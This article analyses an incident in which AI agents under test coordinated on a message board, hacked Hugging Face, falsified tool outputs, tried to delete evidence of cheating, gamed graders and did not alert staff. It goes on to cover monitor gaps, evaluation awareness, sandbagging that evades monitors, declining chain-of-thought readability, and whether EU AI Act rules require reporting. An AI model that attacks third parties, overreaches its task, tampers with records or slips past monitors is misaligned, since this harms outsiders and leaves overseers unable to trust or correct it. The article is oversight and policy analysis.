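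After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task had become more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the research model, which makes it harder to treat the incident as an outlier. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received full credit.

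The review also covered unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during training, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A developer would have needed to weight the count of unauthorised messages by severity to see this change.

OpenAI found both trends in hindsight, using monitoring tools it had tuned to detect this kind of behaviour, so the trends might have been less obvious in June. They still suggest that the rare combination of events explains the break-in better than the agents' earlier behaviour does, because agents had already been leaving each other notes about missing files two months earlier, during ordinary training.

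### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August and spoke in depth with nine of the company's researchers. They also had access to the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full chain of thought.

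They found some 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

In its first account, in July, OpenAI wrote that the models were after the test solutions, but the investigators describe a different motive. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Much of what they did next was an effort to fool that grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test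 made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed.

The evidence for this motive comes from an AI-run classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their chains of thought, 97 agents showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts were the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and many agents had both motives, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both were common.

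It is much clearer that the agents had not simply misunderstood their limits. One agent noted in its chain of thought that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The investigators checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and often found similar reasoning, but never found an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The agents' scruples seldom changed what they did, although a few agents refused to take part, and one proposal to email the owner of a private dataset failed because another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

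### Fooling graders, and sometimes people

At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, contained falsified tool outputs, which were results that the command in the transcript had not produced. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to delete earlier evidence of cheating, but apparently had not succeeded by 13 July, when the period under review ended.

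OpenAI's own report is hard to reconcile with this finding. The company writes that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Greenblatt and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, since OpenAI's appears in a discussion of training. An official who relies on transcripts as evidence would need to know which logs are safe from tampering.

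The agents' deception was overwhelmingly aimed at automated graders and security checks. The investigators searched all the transcripts for attempts to deceive humans and found only rare and fairly weak cases. In one of the clearest, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A search for agents that disguised their chain of thought to fool the grader found none, so anyone reading it at the time could have learned a great deal.

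The agents did not alert anyone either. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, but none in which it did. Some saw no way to report the problem, and others decided that reporting it was not their task.

These results depend heavily on AI analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, its summary of the malicious change at Hugging Face did not make clear that the description of the change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught one. The count of messages is therefore much more reliable than the finding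 that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a biased model could miss attempts at deception.

### Who set the terms

The investigation was arguably not independent, because OpenAI controlled most of its terms. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. Nearly all the material the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later, and only one transcript was from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July.

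Several topics were out of scope:

- the message boards and other incidents during training in May;
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems;
- the extent of the security compromise and how well safeguards worked;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

These limits exclude most of what a regulator would want to check. The investigators could establish what the agents did in the week of the attack, but not how OpenAI's staff handled the signals from May, June and early July. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the staff's response. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings in OpenAI's report, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

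OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so they paraphrased others. They say in their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

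In a footnote, they acknowledge that a subtler pressure affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They still stand by their conclusions.

The way the investigators obtained their data makes the investigation more credible. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. To test this set, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set, selected by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact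 action that produced them, and another six to the agent responsible.

They discovered the falsified outputs only on this third visit. A report based on the company's first selection would have left out one of the most serious findings, and readers would have had no way to know. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the fuller data, which it could have refused to do. Future investigators could ask for this kind of random check from the start.

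Greenblatt called the access "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". That seems fair for the access to raw chains of thought, which companies seldom show to outsiders. It is less convincing for the investigation's scope, because a developer can follow this precedent by letting outsiders inspect its agents' records without disclosing its own decisions.

OpenAI's report does little to fill that gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of OpenAI's employees. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. The investigators, who had seen the instructions, reported that they told agents to use only the specified flaw.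 But nobody has published an account of what the on-call staff discussed on 27 June.

Officials began asking questions after the story became public. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and put 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unlike the outside investigators, a state with subpoena power can demand the internal messages that would show why the run continued.

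## Whether the developer notices the signal

A company can hand over only the records it has, even under subpoena, and reporting rules can make it disclose only what its staff have recognised. If an agent's actions left no record, the company has nothing to report or hand over. If a record exists but nobody has understood it, the company can truthfully say it knows of no incident. Such a record is still better than none, because someone can search it later. OpenAI found several trends in old training data this way, but only after the Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason to look.

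In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They add that log audits help only if the auditors can work out from the logs what happened.

### Four ways to miss a signal

A developer can fail to notice a signal because nobody monitors the activity, the monitor misses it, staff misread the alert, or the alert never reaches anyone with the authority to act. OpenAI has published an example of each.

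OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought before the summer, but it acknowledges in its technical report that it had concentrated on internal use of coding agents rather than on research workloads such as training runs and capability tests. Agents set up the first message board during training and broke into Hugging Face during a test, so both events took place where OpenAI was monitoring least.

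This kind of gap can easily mislead outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that the company withdrew from internal use after it misbehaved, then restored under closer monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. It published this on 20 July, the day its responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The statement may well have been accurate, because it covered one model in limited, monitored use, but an official who took it to describe the whole company would have been wrong.

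Monitors also miss activity in places they cover. OpenAI's security tools had raised alerts about its research systems on 27 June and 5 July, so they were working. But OpenAI says it did not detect the July activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

The long-running model exposed a different weakness in OpenAI's controls. Many of them judged actions one at a time, so they failed when each action looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. In one case the model stated, both in its reasoning and to its user, that it was getting round a control. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows an entire session and replayed a small set of known cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, a model tried, without a good reason, to log in to computing resources belonging to other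 employees. The attempt did no harm, but an official looking for early warnings might not consider it minor.

Even investigators who know what to look for get different results from different detectors. Greenblatt and colleagues ran an AI classifier over the transcripts from the break-in and found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own records. Some earlier searches had put the figure at around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted other ways of fooling the grader. A separate search for successful tampering missed the agent that had founded the message board.

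The clearest misreading was of the 27 June alert, when on-call staff found the message board but still advised that the run could continue. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who slip up from those who lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. A second reviewer can help only with slips. OpenAI's problem looks more like a lack of understanding, since the company writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

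Some information also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but those leaders still did not know about it when tests resumed on 7 July. By then, each important fact had been known to someone at OpenAI, but OpenAI's account does not show that anyone who could have kept the tests off knew them all.

Each of these failures leaves different evidence that an official can request. A misread alert leaves a closed ticket, and a stalled alert leaves messages between staff. People discover what a monitor misses only by testing it on known cases. Unmonitored activity may leave only raw transcripts, if the company kept them, so an official has to ask which systems nobody was monitoring.

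### Trends that nobody was measuring

OpenAI found in its old runs that boundary-probing had become more frequent and serious unauthorised messages between agents had risen sharply. It plotted the serious messages on an enlarged scale, which suggests they were still rare. Cheating had also increased over the training runs that produced the research model.

Officials would want a rising curve like this as an early warning, but nobody had it in June. OpenAI had not calculated the trend and so could not report it, which means a duty to report incidents would not have helped.

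It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have seen the trends if it had looked in time. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that it sometimes wants an agent to take shortcuts, so somebody would have had to decide which ones to count as cheating. OpenAI also searched with hindsight, but the upward trend is credible if it used the same detector throughout, because a better detector would have raised the count at the start of training as well as at the end.

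### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced changes that address all four failures.

| Failure | OpenAI's change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring of frontier models in training, tests and internal coding, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools | Any workload the monitoring has not reached yet |
| A monitor that misses | Monitors examine reasoning, actions and sequences of actions for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get round security | Behaviour that nobody thought to look for |
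| A misread alert | Paged staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | What counts as false |
| An alert that goes nowhere | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes; round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts; a protocol that settles who may stop a run | Alerts that the system ranks too low to page anyone |

The pause rule matters most because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It might have changed the outcome on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, since agents were scanning OpenAI's network, but responders could have dismissed it as a false positive because scanning is normal in a hacking test. The rule will work only if "false positive" means that nothing forbidden happened, not that somebody can explain why it did. OpenAI also describes the rule as an expectation and the notification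 time as a goal. In August it was still working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI has since widened its coverage. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, says the company monitors all use of Astra with tools, including training runs, tests and customers' sessions. That closes much of the gap that hid the message board, at least for this model. Monitored areas can still have gaps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that exercises including METR's attempts to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring have found weaknesses in coverage.

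A monitor that covers everything produces many flags. To compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce a new final turn, and had a monitor grade the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at that level and none above it, against 73 for Sol. But the monitor also flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags at level 3 and 136,000 below it. Nobody can investigate all of those within 30 minutes, so an early sign that looks minor may still go uninvestigated.

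### Would the new system have raised the alarm in July?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In OpenAI's chronology, the first confirmed leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, so the monitor would have had about 52 hours of forbidden activity to detect. If staff had then followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the run most of a day before the leak.

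The claim is plausible for this incident. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, which checks customers' agents before they take risky actions, on a set of runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

But OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and improved its ability to find this type of behaviour, so its detector should do well on that case. OpenAI makes the claim in a single sentence, without describing a test or giving a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and a monitor that flags attempts to get round security could easily have paged staff about agents doing their assigned task. The outside investigators could not settle the question either,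 because OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were outside their scope.

A better test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents that nobody used to tune it, and count both the misses and the false alarms. Until someone runs that test, the claim is decent evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat of the July incident, but weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of incident. The claim also covers only whether the monitor would alert someone, and in June the run continued even though the alert arrived with two weeks to spare.

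### Models that recognise a test

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Detection is difficult partly because a monitor may raise no alarm for reasons other than good behaviour, such as evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

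In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. This awareness does not seem to explain Astra's better record. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol. The comparison cannot rule out suspicions that a model did not write down.

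Outside evaluators found higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra in six settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across the tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

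Tests may also overstate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and was sometimes right. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, these numbers overstate the danger in real use, but AISI did not yet know whether that was so.

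Hidden ability is even harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without alerting even monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance. This does not show that Astra has underperformed without being instructed to. Still, regulators who use test scores to decide how closely to supervise a model could be relying on a deliberately low score, and the model's actions alone would seldom reveal this.

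### Is the reasoning still readable?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), published nine months earlier, found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. A developer that trains away alarming reasoning may therefore see fewer warnings even though the model is just as dangerous.

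OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's reasoning still became less useful for monitoring. OpenAI measured this with a suite of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, in which a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers slip in a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or judge whether it cheated. OpenAI gave one monitor only the reasoning, another only the actions, and a third both. The monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that saw both also generally did worse on Astra, while the one that saw only the actions did better.

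The main cause was that Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When it reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed. In a few tests the gap did not close, because Astra gave a plausible justification that left out what had swayed it. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

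Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested this by pairing exam questions with instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This ability is harmless in itself, but a model would probably need it to mislead a monitor on purpose. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires in innocent-looking text. For now, the risk of Astra misleading a monitor may therefore be greatest in tasks simple enough for it to do without reasoning.

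Other developers describe milder changes. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind calls the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones. After accounting for length, the model has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits still find reasoning that does not match what the model did, although less of it in more powerful models. So people can still read most of what these models write, but can be less confident that it is complete.

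AI agents' reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Davies and Bearman cite a recent OpenAI report, *Suppressing misalignment monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring*, which prints plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning. They presume OpenAI added these because readers would have struggled with the original.

OpenAI can still detect some of Astra's misbehaviour. In one set of tests, it instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of its own systems without being noticed. A specialised monitor that had access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions, and that OpenAI had set to flag anything doubtful, caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses was less reliable at alerting the security team, because Astra sometimes avoided the top priority rating that pages them. This matters for OpenAI's claim about July, which concerned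 models whose reasoning was easier to monitor. With Astra, the system might record the signal without paging anyone.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that the model behaved better than Sol. That argument is partly circular, because evaluation awareness makes good test results less convincing, and the monitoring in real use that is supposed to make up for this has also become weaker. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It adds in the system card that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

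An official who hears that a company's monitors found nothing needs to know how good the monitors are. Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to disclose: whether qualified outsiders can see the model's raw reasoning and relevant details of its design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss, and how much reading the reasoning improves detection. Each has been reported on by at least one of the three companies, but no company has reported on all five. Most of the figures come from the companies' own private tests, which differ too much for an outsider to compare one company's report of finding nothing with another's.

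## Whether EU law requires a report

Whether a developer in the EU must report a warning signal depends mainly on Article 55 of the AI Act. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, it requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

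A lawyer would first ask whether the company is a provider, then whether the Act covers the model, and then whether the event was a serious incident. If it was, the lawyer would ask when the report is due.

### Which texts bind

The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines, unlike the Act, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees with the guidelines can ignore them, but it may then have to persuade a court that its own reading is correct.

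The Code of Practice is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way of complying with Article 55. Companies that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show "alternative adequate means" of complying. Meta said it would not sign, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

Under the Code's glossary (European Commission, 2025), the Act's definition prevails whenever the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act. The Code can therefore set deadlines for signatories to report serious incidents, but it cannot change the Act's definition of a serious incident.

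### The company and the model

The first question, whether the rules cover the company, is easy to answer for the largest developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

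The second question is much harder. Article 3 leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release. On a plain reading, the Act never covers a model that a company doesn't release. That would include the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

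Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how such a model could still fall under the Act. Under Article 3, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer that connects a model to its own code and tools has built such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that developers use for real work inside their own companies.

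They also read the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly. In their view, it protects systems built only for science, such as models that safety researchers train to misbehave and then study. It would not protect a system that speeds up the development of commercial products.

The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

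This route has three weak points. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. A Californian company could also argue that it uses its internal model only in California, not "in the Union". Most importantly, the route depends on the model being in service, and a model that is still in training or having its abilities tested is not obviously in service. The argument is therefore weakest for training runs and tests, where the summer's most serious signals arose.

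Other parts of the Act suggest that legislators meant to cover at least some development. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Recital 115 describes the duty to report as arising where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A company could plausibly reply that these passages concern only the development of models that eventually reach the market. But that reading would oddly make the duty to report depend on whether the company later releases the model, which nobody can know at the time of the incident.

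### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or to the environment.

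Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, the products that companies build around models, while Article 55 concerns the models themselves. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines apply the same four harms to general-purpose models. Companies have less help with what "serious" means. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, but the draft expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

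All four items are harmful outcomes, so a model that lies to its overseers, edits a log or tries to copy itself has not caused a serious incident until one of them follows.

Cyberattacks are not on the list either, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". If a break-in caused none of the four harms, a signatory would have a deadline for reporting it under the Code but arguably no duty to report it under the Act. The Commission could answer that a serious breach nearly always damages property or exposes personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right under EU law. This argument is convincing for a large data theft, but less so for an agent that only logs in to a stranger's server and looks around.

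The Code recognises near misses, defined as situations where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories do not have to report them individually. If a serious incident happens, the company's report on it must include any related pattern its monitoring has detected, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of a warning signal through this route only after a serious incident has happened.

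### When the report is due

The Act's reporting deadline is "without undue delay", with no set number of days. Under the Code, the deadline for a signatory's initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
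| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. That report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The company writes this analysis itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

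OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, so under the Code it had five days, until 25 July, to report. That deadline fell two weeks after the break-in began and four days after OpenAI told the public. Neither the alert on 27 June nor the compromise that responders found on 5 July started the five-day period, because as far as staff knew, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company.

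Signatories also promise to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news and social media. This could matter when the victim learns of an incident first, as Hugging Face did. The Code does not specify how thoroughly each developer should have searched its own records after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July.

### What the AI Office learns about internal models

Although the Act focuses on the market, signatories' commitments also cover internal use, because the Code defines "use" to include a company's own use of its model. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must run lighter tests at set points throughout its life. They describe these processes in a Safety and Security Framework and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the Framework's approval.

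The Framework describes procedures. Most of the detail about a particular model is in a second document, the Model Report, which must include:

- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind;
- the results of relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
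- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

The last item would cover the decline in readable reasoning that OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra. The random samples are also valuable because they give officials material that the company did not select. The company must also include any transcript that substantially affects its understanding of a risk.

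The weakness is that a signatory owes the report only when it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim version. A model that stays inside the company needs no report. Kwon and Casper warn that European regulators may therefore know a company's general policies, and hear of incidents once they have happened, without knowing what its internal models can do.

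In each Model Report, the company must describe to the AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. This might alert the office to a powerful successor, but such a high-level description would not reveal that the future model's agents had begun leaving one another messages.

After release, signatories must update the report if something has "materially undermined" their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses. Even if nothing has undermined that case, a company must generally send an update every six months for its most capable models on the market. Kwon and Casper object that the company decides what counts as material. An internal model may gain new tools, training and permissions week by week, with no single change large enough to require an update.

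The AI Office can ask for more, but Kwon and Casper argue that a power to request documents is of limited use to officials who do not know which systems exist. This is their most persuasive point about the EU, because even if courts accept their broad reading of the Act and apply it to internal models, officials might still not know that a given model exists.

### Three signals under the EU test

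Suppose an agent built on a released model escapes its sandbox and reaches another of the developer's own servers, where staff stop it. The company and the model both meet the test, but nobody has suffered any of the four harms, so Article 55 does not require a report. Under the Code, this is at most a near miss. The company might update its Model Report if it had justified releasing the model by arguing that the sandbox would prevent escapes.

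The answer changes if the agent gains access to the model's own weights, because the Code's definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" by the model itself. The agent would not have to send the weights anywhere. A signatory would then have five days to report, even if everything had happened on its own computers. However, the Act's list of harms still applies, and the company could argue that access alone had not seriously harmed any property.

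Log tampering is harder to fit under the rules. The Code treats evading oversight as a form of deception, and companies are supposed to consider it when they assess a model. But no reporting deadline applies if an agent only deletes the record of its actions. If the tampering contributed to a serious incident, the company would have to explain it in the root-cause analysis, provided enough of the record survived. The Code's introduction warns that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident.

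An intrusion into another company is the clearest of the three cases. If a released model carries out a serious cyberattack, a signatory has five days to report it under the Code, and the victim's losses may well also meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. If the model was unreleased and under test, its developer can still argue that the Act never applied. The EU rules are therefore most likely to produce a report when a model has harmed an outsider, who may already have noticed.

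### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that EU law required OpenAI to report the incident, but that it may not require reports of future incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a separate, earlier article in the same publication, used the incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

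The doubts about whether EU law requires a report concern the research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. Constantin reported that lawyers have told the press the Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover models still being tested.

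The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3 defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather reliable data, and OpenAI had planned no such trial. Read literally, that definition excludes an accidental escape. But it would be strange for the law to regulate a careful trial on volunteers and not an unplanned attack on a third party's servers.

A stronger argument for a duty to report rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents ran on instead of the research model. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for work before release could not cover it. Switching off some of its safeguards would not have made it a different model, because the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. An incident also needs to lead to harm only "directly or indirectly", so Sol's agents need not have done most of the damage. This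 argument would not cover a test that used only an unreleased model, so a future break-in during such a test could escape the duty.

The harm must still be serious. The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, but the Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, and Euractiv observed that the law is not entirely clear about how severe the harm must be. The break-in easily fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, though it is less certain to meet the Act's definition. Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion seems right for this case, but the legal basis for the duty to report is weaker than one would expect for the most serious known incident of its kind.

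OpenAI notified the AI Office, so no court has had to decide whether the law required a report. The notification does not establish that it was required, since a cautious company may report an event when it is unsure whether it must. The Code encourages this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before it told the public on 21 July. On 31 July, Reuters quoted a senior Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public. The official expected more information from both companies and said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". A bilateral notice is not necessarily a formal report, but Euractiv later confirmed that OpenAI had reported the break-in to the AI Office.

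Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a second incident, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported in September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both outlets mention a Commission warning that incident reports are not just a "tick-box" exercise, so they may have understood the same remarks differently.

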